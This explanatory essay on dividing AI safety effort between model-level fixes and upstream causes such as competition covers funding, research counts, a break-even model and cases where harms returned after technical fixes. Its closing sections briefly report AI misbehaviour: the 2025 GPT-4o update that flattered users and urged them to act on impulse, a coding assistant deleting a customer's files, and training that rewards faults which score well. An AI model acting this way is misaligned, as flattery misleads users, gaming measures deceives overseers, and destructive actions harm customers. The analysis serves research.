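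*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the same problem between two countries racing to deploy a risky technology. It finds that a safety improvement can increase the total risk by tempting the countries to deploy more dangerous versions. It also finds that once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the risk.

By June 2026 Casper opposed much alignment research on these grounds. He told Shapira about the Jevons paradox, the argument that more efficient steam engines could lead people to burn more coal in total. Similarly, if alignment research makes powerful systems less risky to build, companies may build so many more that the overall risk rises. Casper said he would probably press a button to halt research on aligning systems smarter than people. He exempted work that removes dangerous abilities from models, including his own.

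The models support that conclusion less strongly than Casper's button would require. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions about how a company wins and how the improvement applies at every level of performance. Risk compensation usually offsets only part of the benefit, as people have argued about seat belts. It also stops when a company cannot build anything more powerful at a reasonable cost. Careless companies are likely to be at that limit already, so a safety improvement helps most with them. It may help less with a moderately careful company that has been holding back.

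Rules can also stop developers from using safety gains to move faster. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single laboratory during 18 months of rapid progress. A regulator makes the laboratory move computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Capability research keeps its usual share, so more powerful models arrive on the same dates as they would without the rule. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These starting risks are assumptions, and the results are not forecasts. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed rule becomes riskier if safety research also advances capabilities, and notes that inspectors would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart.

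The worry is therefore strongest for methods that make a model both more obedient and more useful, which are often the ones with the lowest safety tax. It is much weaker for network taps and tests of dangerous abilities, since neither makes a model more attractive to customers. Alignment can also help someone with bad intentions get what they want from a model, but *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of that effect as an open empirical question and the effect alone as no reason to abandon alignment. The paper recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of how malicious or irresponsible people could use the method. That assessment could also cover whether the method would lead a developer to release a model sooner.

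## How AI safety effort is divided, and when the division is wrong

Most reported funding goes to researching models, testing them, or recruiting and training people. Work aimed directly at competition, liability or market structure seems to get much less. The difference is hard to measure because the largest funder publishes no total for such work, and because funders and researchers disagree about how to classify evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

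### Philanthropic grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder in the field. According to its September 2026 announcement, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expected the year's total to pass $1 billion. Coefficient also funds AI policy, but the announcement gives no figure for that.

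The announcement names four large AI grants. A new alignment organisation called Resolution gets $160 million, Redwood Research gets more than $70 million over two years, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gets $10 million to set up an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. These three are mostly model-level. The fourth, $68 million over three years, goes to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is adding research on economics, so it counts as mixed. None of the four is mainly upstream, but Coefficient picked them to illustrate its growing ambitions, so they are a poor sample of everything it funds.

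The best overview of the rest of the field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, updated on November 1. It lists 13 funders, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion. The total counts some money twice, since funders sometimes give through one another, and many of the figures are estimates. Manifund describes each funder's priorities but doesn't divide the money by type of work, so the last column below is this reference's judgement.

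| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Priorities | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks from AI | Mostly model-level and mixed, with an unknown amount upstream |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Model safety, defences against biological and cyber attacks, young people | Mixed |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Advising large donors, frontier AI | Unclear |
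| Macroscopic | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | Mixed, with governance its only named AI programme |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | International cooperation, governance and safety capacity in Asia and Europe | Mostly upstream |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Restrictions on AI, such as liability laws and speed limits, and some technical controls | Mixed |

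If only Astralis is counted as an upstream funder, upstream work gets about 5% of total funding. If Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a small German fund that supports work on international agreements are also counted, the share is about 15%. Neither number is a firm limit, because Coefficient supports governance work that this estimate leaves out, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund also funds a lot of technical research and Macroscopic's total includes causes other than AI.

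In one upstream project, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting supervised inspections between rival AI companies. These inspections would address mistrust between the companies, as network taps do between states.

The total also depends on who counts as an AI safety funder. Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026) describes Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million fund set up by ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Counting a fifth of that as upstream spending in 2026 would raise the 15% to about 19%. But the fund's stated targets are democracy, education and creative work, and little of its money may reach the causes in dispute here.

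### Government programmes

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, lists 79 grants and public programmes worth about $764 million. Governments account for roughly $339 million of that. The largest items are $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its associated programmes, $74 million for research on safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research agency, and $36.5 million for Canada's institute. Many of these figures are announced budgets covering several years, so they can't be compared directly with a year of grants.

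According to the post, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. That may have been true for a while, but Coefficient now expects to commit about three times as much in one year as the post lists for all governments combined.

AISI is best treated as mixed. It does model-level work by testing models and running the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. But in paying staff to do this work, it also employs people who understand advanced models, which helps make up for the lack of competence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw in regulators.

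*A Genealogy of AI Safety* classifies Britain's original £100 million (about $125 million) AI taskforce as field-building, but the Canadian and Australian institutes as evaluations. Moving the taskforce to evaluations would raise that category's share from 13% to 29% and cut field-building's from 43% to 26%.

The post also reports that governance received $18.4 million in 2023 and technical safety $24.6 million. If those figures are representative, the division was much closer to even then, and technical budgets have since moved further ahead. I would be slow to rely on them, though, because the post's coverage is patchy. It finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, which is hard to believe for such a popular topic. Manifund has since built a much larger database, described in *Announcing Trace*, with more than 4,500 grants worth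 $2.8 billion. Users can sort it by cause area, but the announcement doesn't give a split.

### Research by companies and universities

Papers are a rough guide to what companies work on. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 9,439 generative AI papers published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They counted 1,178 as safety or reliability research and used a language model to sort these into eight categories. Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, both of which grew quickly. Policy and governance remained a low priority throughout.

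Strauss and colleagues instead criticize companies for neglecting what happens after a product is released. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. A study of chatbot errors in hospitals would help fill that gap without addressing competition between developers. So the paper supports the claim that company research is narrow, but it offers little evidence about how much upstream research would be enough.

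Strauss and colleagues suggest that the imbalance exists partly because companies, which have the best data on how their products cause harm, also have the most to lose by publishing it. If that is why companies study models in the laboratory instead, then how safety effort is divided is itself partly the result of an upstream cause. Strauss and colleagues infer this from lawsuits and from what companies publish, and they didn't test it against other explanations. They also attribute the imbalance to a common belief in the field that the main danger lies in the model.

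Counting published papers misses some of the work. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because it was keeping results from competitors. Paper counts also don't reflect the resources each paper required. An essay on competition law needs far less computing power than an experiment on a large model.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) looked at a wider set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

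The field's apparent neglect of upstream causes is partly a result of Silva's definition, which counted a paper as safety research if its main focus was aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A paper on liability law would hardly qualify, and its author would probably send it to a law journal anyway.

*Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook addiction and the loss of human skills, put safety at about 12% of papers in 2025, nearly twice Silva's figure. It used a broader definition of safety and a somewhat different set of conferences.

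Training on human feedback raises the same problem. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 preprints on this and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting all of them as safety research makes the share of safety work done at the model level look very large, though much of this work is now ordinary product development.

### Where evaluations belong

The split depends most on how evaluations are classified. Longterm Wiki (2026) reports an analysis that found that 68% of the $28 million in known technical safety grants made by Open Philanthropy in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. All $28 million counts as model-level work if evaluations do, but only about $9 million does if evaluations are classified as mixed.

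Coefficient's own categories allow a third answer. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on policy, law, international coordination and "technical AI governance". According to a listing by Granted AI, the last of these includes model evaluations, standards and the governance of computing power. Coefficient has therefore paid for evaluations as technical safety work and also invited proposals for them as governance work. Counting all evaluations as governance would make 68% of the 2024 technical grants upstream, which is surely too high.

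It makes more sense to classify an evaluation by its use. A test is part of a model-level fix when a developer uses it to guide retraining, and part of an upstream change when a regulator uses it to decide whether a company may release the model. Many tests serve both purposes, and a funder often can't know in advance which will matter more, so "mixed" is usually the accurate label.

Strauss and colleagues instead divide research by whether it takes place before or after release, and they treat most evaluations as pre-release work. When they used two language models to check this, only around 15% to 35% of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with what happens after release. Reclassifying those papers would change their main result somewhat, but it would not change the small number of papers on policy and governance.

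Even the 2024 funding total depends on what one counts. Open Philanthropy's public database listed about $28 million for technical safety, the organisation itself gave a figure of about $50 million, and its later figure of $168 million also covers security and field-building. An estimate of the share going to model-level work could use any of the three as its total.

Model-level work gets more funding than upstream work under most reasonable definitions. However, there is enough mixed work that classifying it differently can change the apparent gap severalfold. A specific ratio, such as nine dollars to one, would therefore be falsely precise.

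### Where experts rank competition

Critics of the present division can point out that experts consider competition one of the most serious risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The experts rated the likely severity of 24 risks over five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

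"Competitive dynamics" tied for first place with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, each with a mean of 3.49. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments carried on as before. They gave higher chances to dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and to weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%).

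The ranking supports the critics less than it appears to. Competition is thought to cause harm by making other risks on the list more likely, including dangerous capabilities and unsafe systems, so ranking it beside them compares a cause with some of its own effects. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so people who study races between developers had more influence on how severe those races were rated. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competition didn't make the top five.

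In a second scenario, governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The chance of a catastrophe from competition then falls by more than half, to 7%. The chances of one from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks each fall by a bit under half, to 12%. On its face, this suggests that experts think competition is at least as manageable as the more technical dangers.

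But the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies, such as a treaty or modest reporting rules. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk was, and they caution that the falls may reflect measures already under way. The study is decent evidence that experts worry about competition, but almost no evidence about whether a grant to reduce competition would do more good than a grant for alignment research.

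### When a large share is too large

A field over-invests in model-level work if spending the next dollar on upstream work instead would reduce risk more. The current split of funding doesn't show whether this is the case. For example, model-level work might get $900 million and upstream work $100 million. If another $10 million would reduce risk by 0.02 percentage points when spent on model-level work and by 0.01 points when spent upstream, the field is spending too little on model-level work, even though that work already gets 90% of the money.

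The share of funding that goes to technical work is still some evidence of how much good more money would do there. Funders tend to pick the best projects first, so extra money usually does less good as a field grows, and Coefficient's technical spending has grown very quickly. But Coefficient says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that it still turns down good proposals. If so, returns to technical work may not have fallen far, though a funder's opinion of its own opportunities should be treated with some caution.

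The shortage of people also limits what moving money can achieve. A mathematician who joins Tsimerman's institute is unlikely to be a good lobbyist, and the grant that would have hired her may achieve very little at a policy group that can't find staff. In that case the next dollar should perhaps go to training policy specialists, which would be classed as field-building in most tallies.

Philanthropists have a separate reason to favor upstream work. AI companies pay for much model-level research because it improves their products, so a charitable grant may partly replace money that a company would have spent. Companies have much less reason to pay for laws that would restrain them, and their money would make such work less credible. Philanthropy could therefore be spending too much on model-level research even if the field as a whole is not. Some funders already limit their financial ties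 to AI companies. According to Manifund, Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies, and Coefficient by default gives away its stakes in the AI companies it invests in so that its policy funding remains independent.

### A break-even model

A small model shows what the choice depends on. It is this reference's own, and the numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose that AI carries a yearly risk *h* of catastrophe for *T* years. A model-level fix removes a share *s* of the risk immediately. After *d* years, a fraction *ρ* of what it removed returns by other routes. The fix averts:

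h·s·[d + (1−ρ)(T−d)]

The first *d* years count in full, and after that only the part that hasn't returned counts. Upstream work costs the same but succeeds only with probability *p*. Success takes *L* years, and from then on the risk is lower by a share *u*. On average, upstream work averts:

h·p·u·(T−L)

In this example, the risk is 1% a year for ten years. The fix removes a fifth of it (s = 0.2) and holds fully for two years. Upstream work takes three years, has a 20% chance of success and would halve the risk if it succeeded (u = 0.5). Over the remaining seven years, upstream work averts an expected 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 7, or 0.70 percentage points. The fix averts 2.0 points if none of the harm it prevents returns after the first two years, 1.2 if half returns and 0.4 if all of it does. Upstream work is better only if the share that returns, ρ, is above about 0.81.

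Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Fix averts if nothing returns | Fix averts if everything returns | Upstream work averts | Upstream work is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.0 points | 0.4 points | 0.70 points | more than 81% returns |
| Chance of upstream success is 10% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.35 | never |
| Chance of upstream success is 40% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.40 | more than 38% returns |
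| Upstream change takes five years | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.50 | more than 94% returns |
| The danger lasts five years | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | never |
| The danger lasts 20 years | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.70 | more than 64% returns |

The second row is the most awkward for advocates of upstream work. The technical fix is the better choice there even if all of the risk returns, because two years of protection are worth more than a 10% chance of a lasting improvement. So evidence that harms come back doesn't by itself show that the field puts too much effort into models.

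The yearly risk *h* appears in both formulas and cancels out of the comparison. People who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on how to divide a budget, even if they disagree about how large it should be.

The starting numbers favor the fix because they leave out the chance of failure, and research often fails. If the project had only a 35% chance of producing the fix, it would avert 0.70 points on average if nothing returned, which is no better than upstream work. With any return, it would avert less than upstream work.

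The break-even point also depends on when the risk occurs. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models were still limited, which suggests that most of the danger lies ahead. Suppose the same ten points of risk all fall in the last seven years. The fix's two good years then come before any of the risk, upstream change arrives just in time, and the break-even point drops from 81% to 50%. But the calculation also assumes that an upstream success lasts. Laws and policies can be undone, as President Biden's executive order on AI was in January 2025, and a fair comparison would allow for that.

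For a real grant, both *s* and *p* would be far smaller, since no single grant removes a fifth of the risk from AI. Shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change the break-even point. The important comparison is between *s* and *p* per dollar, which can't be inferred from the current size of each budget.

People who disagree about how to divide AI safety effort mostly disagree about three quantities that can't be estimated by counting grants or papers. The first is how much of a harm returns after a fix, and how soon. The second is how much competition contributes to the risk, since a treaty that ended the race would not greatly reduce a risk that has other main causes. The third is how likely upstream change is, and whether it would come soon enough to matter.

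## Whether harms return after a technical fix: cases outside AI

How much of a prevented harm comes back is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it in fields much older than AI safety. They need to compare the fall in the targeted harm with the fall in total harm. If a fix prevents 100 deaths a year of one kind but total deaths fall by only 70, then other kinds of death have offset 30% of the benefit, provided that nothing else changed. Most of the disputes below are about whether something else did change.

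These cases became well known because their outcomes surprised people, and they point in different directions. They aren't a random sample of technical fixes, so we can't use them to estimate how often harms return on average and apply that rate to AI. They are more useful for finding out what makes harms likely to return.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Each pill contained a large dose meant to enter the body over twelve hours, but crushing it released the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill in the United States with a version that was much harder to crush. The root condition did not change, since many Americans were still dependent on opioids.

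The fix reduced misuse of OxyContin, with self-reported misuse falling by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But the death rate from heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people over the same years.

Those two trends don't prove a connection, because states were also closing corrupt pain clinics and monitoring prescriptions. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compared states. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, states' heroin death rates were almost unrelated to their rates of OxyContin misuse. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which makes the other policies a less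 likely explanation.

The national heroin death rate rose by 101% from 2010 to 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21% if OxyContin had not been reformulated, which would make the reformulation responsible for up to 80% of the growth. To get that figure, they had to predict what would have happened in a state with no earlier OxyContin misuse, though no such state existed.

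Total overdose deaths are better evidence of whether the harm returned than heroin deaths alone. Alpert and colleagues found no overall reduction in overdose deaths and concluded that substitution had "completely unraveled the benefits". Their estimates are too imprecise to support such a strong claim. Deaths from prescription opioids were already growing faster in states with more misuse, which made later changes hard to measure, so they could have missed a moderate fall in total deaths.

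Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used monthly data to find when each trend changed. Oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Consumption of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks did not turn downwards at that time. In their summary, they state that a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death, but their analysis shows only that they couldn't rule this out.

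Their comparison of four groups of states is more informative. They sorted states by oxycodone use before 2010 and by heroin deaths, a rough sign of how easy heroin was to get. Where both were high, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall after the reformulation and may have risen slightly. Where oxycodone use was high but heroin was scarcer, combined deaths grew more slowly than before. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant. The pill and the demand were much the same in both, so the availability of a substitute probably affected how much harm came back.

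Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute the role of heroin. Earlier researchers couldn't separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone in national data, but the Washington Post had since won a court order releasing records of every pain pill sold from 2006 to 2014. Zhang and Guth found that OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or roughly 20% after adjusting for its strength. The other pills could still be crushed. They calculate that generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in cities where OxyContin misuse had been common. Heroin deaths later rose where generic oxycodone had been common, and earlier exposure to OxyContin did not predict them. When Zhang and Guth left generic oxycodone out of the same analysis, OxyContin exposure did predict heroin deaths, as in the earlier research.

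Alpert and colleagues had measured exposure by a state's oxycodone supply, with similar results, but that measure also combines the brand with generics, so it can't settle the matter. Surveys don't settle it either. In one survey they cite, of 153 OxyContin users, a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had turned to heroin, but the participants came from treatment programmes and may not resemble other users. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* calls the evidence on causes limited and mixed, and notes that some studies place the move to heroin before 2010.

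This dispute matters a great deal for the history of heroin but less for whether harms return, since none of the three studies detected a fall in total deaths nationwide. Many people moved to a deadlier drug if Alpert and colleagues are right, whereas most moved to a nearly identical drug that the fix had never covered if Zhang and Guth are. The second account doesn't require a metamechanism, because the fix blocked one option and left an older one available.

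Competition affected which fix for opioid abuse the public got and when. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 80 internal company documents. Purdue first proposed a crush-resistant opioid pill to protect its patents and keep a generic competitor out. It slowed the work after winning a patent case in 2006, and released the pill in 2010, when it expected new rules for opioid makers.

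DiMario and colleagues also describe an earlier case that officials regarded as a success. In 1982 the maker of Talwin, another painkiller, added an ingredient that blocked the drug's effect when people injected it. Arrests and emergency visits involving Talwin fell. But heroin was also becoming cheaper, and it is still unclear how much of the decline came from the new formula. Counting only the harm from a repaired product tends to overstate how well the repair worked.

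These findings cover only the first few years. Evans and colleagues point out that if fewer people misuse painkillers, fewer should eventually start using heroin. They roughly estimate that the new pill might prevent about 120 deaths a year in the long run, which is very few compared with the more than 10,000 Americans killed by heroin in 2014.

### Household gas in Britain

British suppliers once made household gas from coal, and it contained poisonous carbon monoxide. During the 1960s and early 1970s they gradually removed the poison, largely because they were switching to cheaper sources of gas. *British gas suicide story and its criminological implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that gas accounted for about 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same period, yearly suicides by all methods fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide continued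 to increase in most other European countries.

If gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963, gas suicides fell by about 2,290 a year, while total suicides fell by 2,021. The simplest reading is that suicides by other methods replaced about 12% of the prevented gas deaths. The true share could be lower, because suicide might otherwise have risen as it did elsewhere in Europe. It could also be higher if something else was reducing suicide at the same time.

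Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already considered that second possibility. He found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less poisonous, and he thought neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. Suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups. This increase may mean that some of the harm returned through other methods, or it may have happened even if the gas had not changed.

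The fall in total suicides seemed smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity*, a 1989 follow-up, Clarke and Mayhew concluded that an unrelated rise in other suicides had hidden the benefit there. This may be right, but it is also the explanation that best suits their wider argument that removing opportunities prevents crime. In *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000) reanalysed the figures for England and Wales from 1950 to 1975 and found more mixed results. Among women and younger men, increases in suicide by other methods partly offset the fall in gas suicides, while among older men the increase was only modest. The three researchers attribute the decline in suicide during the 1960s only partly to the change in gas.

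Among men in England and Wales, the rate fell from 145 per million in 1963 to 91 in 1975, then rose to 120 by 1990. Even if all of that rise were a delayed return of the harm, which is unlikely given how much else changed in those years, just under half of the improvement would have remained.

The fix did not address the distress behind these deaths. Much of the benefit lasted, probably in part because a suicidal crisis is often brief and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide. Clarke and Mayhew concluded more broadly that opportunity can affect whether something happens at all, even when the motive is strong. National totals fit that explanation but can't show what happened to any individual. The change also reached every home on the supply, and no business stood to gain by offering a replacement for the danger it removed.

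### Drivers in safer cars

Evans and colleagues compared the OxyContin result with an argument by the economist Sam Peltzman. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman examined the safety devices the United States had required in new cars since the 1960s, such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman expected risk compensation to offset some of that benefit, because drivers want speed as well as safety and would drive faster in a safer car.

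To test the idea, he estimated how road deaths before the rules had depended on factors such as income, alcohol and speed, then used that relationship to project deaths after the rules. Actual deaths were about as high as projected, so he concluded that drivers had offset virtually the whole benefit. The national figures also suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians were dying, though his comparison of states did not show this. This method is fragile because any error in the projection looks like a change in driving.

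Later researchers had better data but still disagreed. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states that made seat belts compulsory at different times. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) came closer to Peltzman's view in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They followed individual drivers and found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had used the added safety to travel faster.

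The results may differ partly because the devices do. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working and may brake later because of them, but they can't feel that a steering column is designed to collapse in a crash. It would be a mistake to treat either result as the general rule. The strong version of Peltzman's theory, in which drivers always return to the same level of danger, is very hard to reconcile with the long-run record. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2014. Better roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving contributed to that fall, so it doesn't measure the effect of car design, but drivers plainly did not cancel out the gains in safety.

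Peltzman's evidence on pedestrians is still a reason for some caution. A driver who speeds up endangers himself as well as others, which limits how much risk he will take. That limit is weaker when other people bear nearly all the danger.

### Crime that moves and safety that spreads

Criminologists have collected the most evidence on whether harms return after a technical fix. When a town fits better locks or lights a car park, the people who used to steal there still want money and may steal somewhere else, which criminologists call displacement. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, containing 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure had not covered, perhaps because offenders didn't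 know exactly where the protection ended.

The first figure counts how often researchers saw any displacement, not the share of crime that came back. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare amounts, the amount of crime that moved nearby was usually smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved. However, researchers mostly look in neighbouring streets, so they could easily miss a burglar who moves to another city or takes up fraud. The review is therefore good evidence that crime uncommonly returns in full over short distances, but it is rather weak evidence about anything further away.

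If a fix also reduces harm outside its target, the share of harm that returns in the break-even model, *ρ*, is negative, and the fix is worth more than its direct effect. Estimates that count only returning harm leave out this possibility.

### Commercial aviation

Flying has become much safer even though airlines have competed hard for decades. American carriers have competed harder since 1978, when Congress let them set their own fares and routes. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculate that the worldwide risk of death fell by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This suggests that commercial pressure does not reliably bring harm back.

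Investigators often found the faults behind that record, engineers made many of the repairs, and regulators usually forced airlines to adopt them. The response to one crash included both technical and institutional changes. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA never received the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon required large airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when the ground is too close. In 1976, NASA also began running a confidential system through which crews from any airline could report near misses.

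Accident totals don't show how much of the later improvement came from the alarm and how much from the reporting system. Comparing countries helps a little, because airlines everywhere buy much the same aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk of death was more than 30 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest, so technology alone doesn't produce the best records. But those countries also differ in pilot training, airports and the age of their fleets, so the whole gap can't be attributed to regulation.

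The Boeing 737 MAX case hints more directly at the pressures regulation had been restraining. Boeing developed the plane under pressure from a competing Airbus model and added flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the work of approving the plane to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A familiar commercial pressure had led to harm in a new way, through a part of the system with little oversight. This was one episode in a very safe period, so it supports the case for regulation but doesn't show how much regulation contributed to that safety.

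Aviation is therefore quite good evidence that technical fixes can help while companies continue to compete, though it is poor evidence that they work without upstream change.

### What seems to predict return

| Case | Was there a close substitute? | Who gained from it? | Root condition | How much harm returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin | Yes, generic oxycodone and often heroin | Users and sellers | Steady demand | Possibly all in the first few years |
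| Household gas | Not for most people | No business | Often a passing state | Perhaps 12% by 1975, more in some groups |
| Safer cars | Yes, faster driving | Drivers | Steady wish to save time | Estimates run from none to all |
| Crime prevention | Sometimes | Offenders | Varies | Usually less than the gain |
| Aviation | Few that regulators allowed | Airlines and manufacturers | Steady competition | Little, under strong regulation |

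With only five cases and outcomes known in advance, a pattern could easily appear by chance. The best evidence for the first column comes from the opioid case, where Evans and colleagues compared states that received the same fix but differed in access to heroin. The evidence from the other cases comes from looser comparisons.

A substitute does more damage when someone profits from finding it. Heroin dealers wanted customers, but nobody stood to make money by undoing the change to household gas. Sellers, like users, can also adapt. Alpert and colleagues cite research finding that controls on particular methamphetamine ingredients affected prices only briefly because producers switched to unregulated ones.

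An evaluation that stops after two years can make a technical fix look too successful, because it would miss harms that return slowly. The gap in smoking between richer and poorer Americans, for example, took decades to open. A person in a passing crisis may never look for a way around a fix, but a company or a smuggler can keep looking for years.

AI development shares the worst of these features in some areas and hardly any of them in others. Developers face steady pressure to release early, and a developer that gains by avoiding a costly precaution has skilled people who can find a way around it within months. Much of the danger falls on outsiders, as it did on the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. In these respects, a costly AI safeguard is more like the OxyContin reformulation than the change in household gas.

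Preventing deliberate misuse depends more on how many of the available models have safeguards. Someone refused by a well-protected model may be able to use another company's model, or one that anyone can download and alter. If the alternative is nearly as capable, safeguards on the first model may achieve as little as a crush-resistant pill with a fifth of the market. If the alternative is a much weaker model, it is a poor substitute, as heroin was in states where it was harder to find. The safeguards could then prevent a good deal of harm even though determined people keep trying.

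With ordinary faults, by contrast, nobody is looking for another way to cause the harm. When a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, neither the customer nor the developer wants the files gone, so a repair should mostly last unless users respond by giving the assistant more freedom. But training rewards whatever behaviour scores well. If a fault helped a model score highly, fixing it may lead the same training process to produce another fault with the same advantage, without anyone intending it.

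AI also lacks much of what helped aviation. Airliner designs change slowly, so a repair made in 1975 could still protect passengers decades later, and regulators could require it on every large aircraft. AI developers replace their models within months, and no worldwide regulator can make all of them adopt a fix.

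## Whether harms return after a technical fix: cases in AI

AI developers have fixed several faults and later seen some of the harm return. Whether this supports working on upstream causes depends on why the harm returned.

A return is market-driven if somebody gains customers, money or time by bringing the harm back, as heroin dealers gained customers after the reformulation of OxyContin. A technical return can happen without anyone gaining from it. Typically, a developer corrects one bad result of training a model on an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and the same training then produces another.

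A rough test of whether a harm returned for technical reasons or because of competition is to ask whether a developer with no competitors would have had the same problem. If so, the remedy is probably a better training method, and easing competition would do little. The test can mislead, because a hurried developer may settle for a measure it knows is poor. Competition would then have contributed to a failure that also has a technical cause, but proving this would require evidence of why the developer chose that measure, which companies seldom publish.

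### Flattery in chatbots

Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in early work that larger language models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller models did.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

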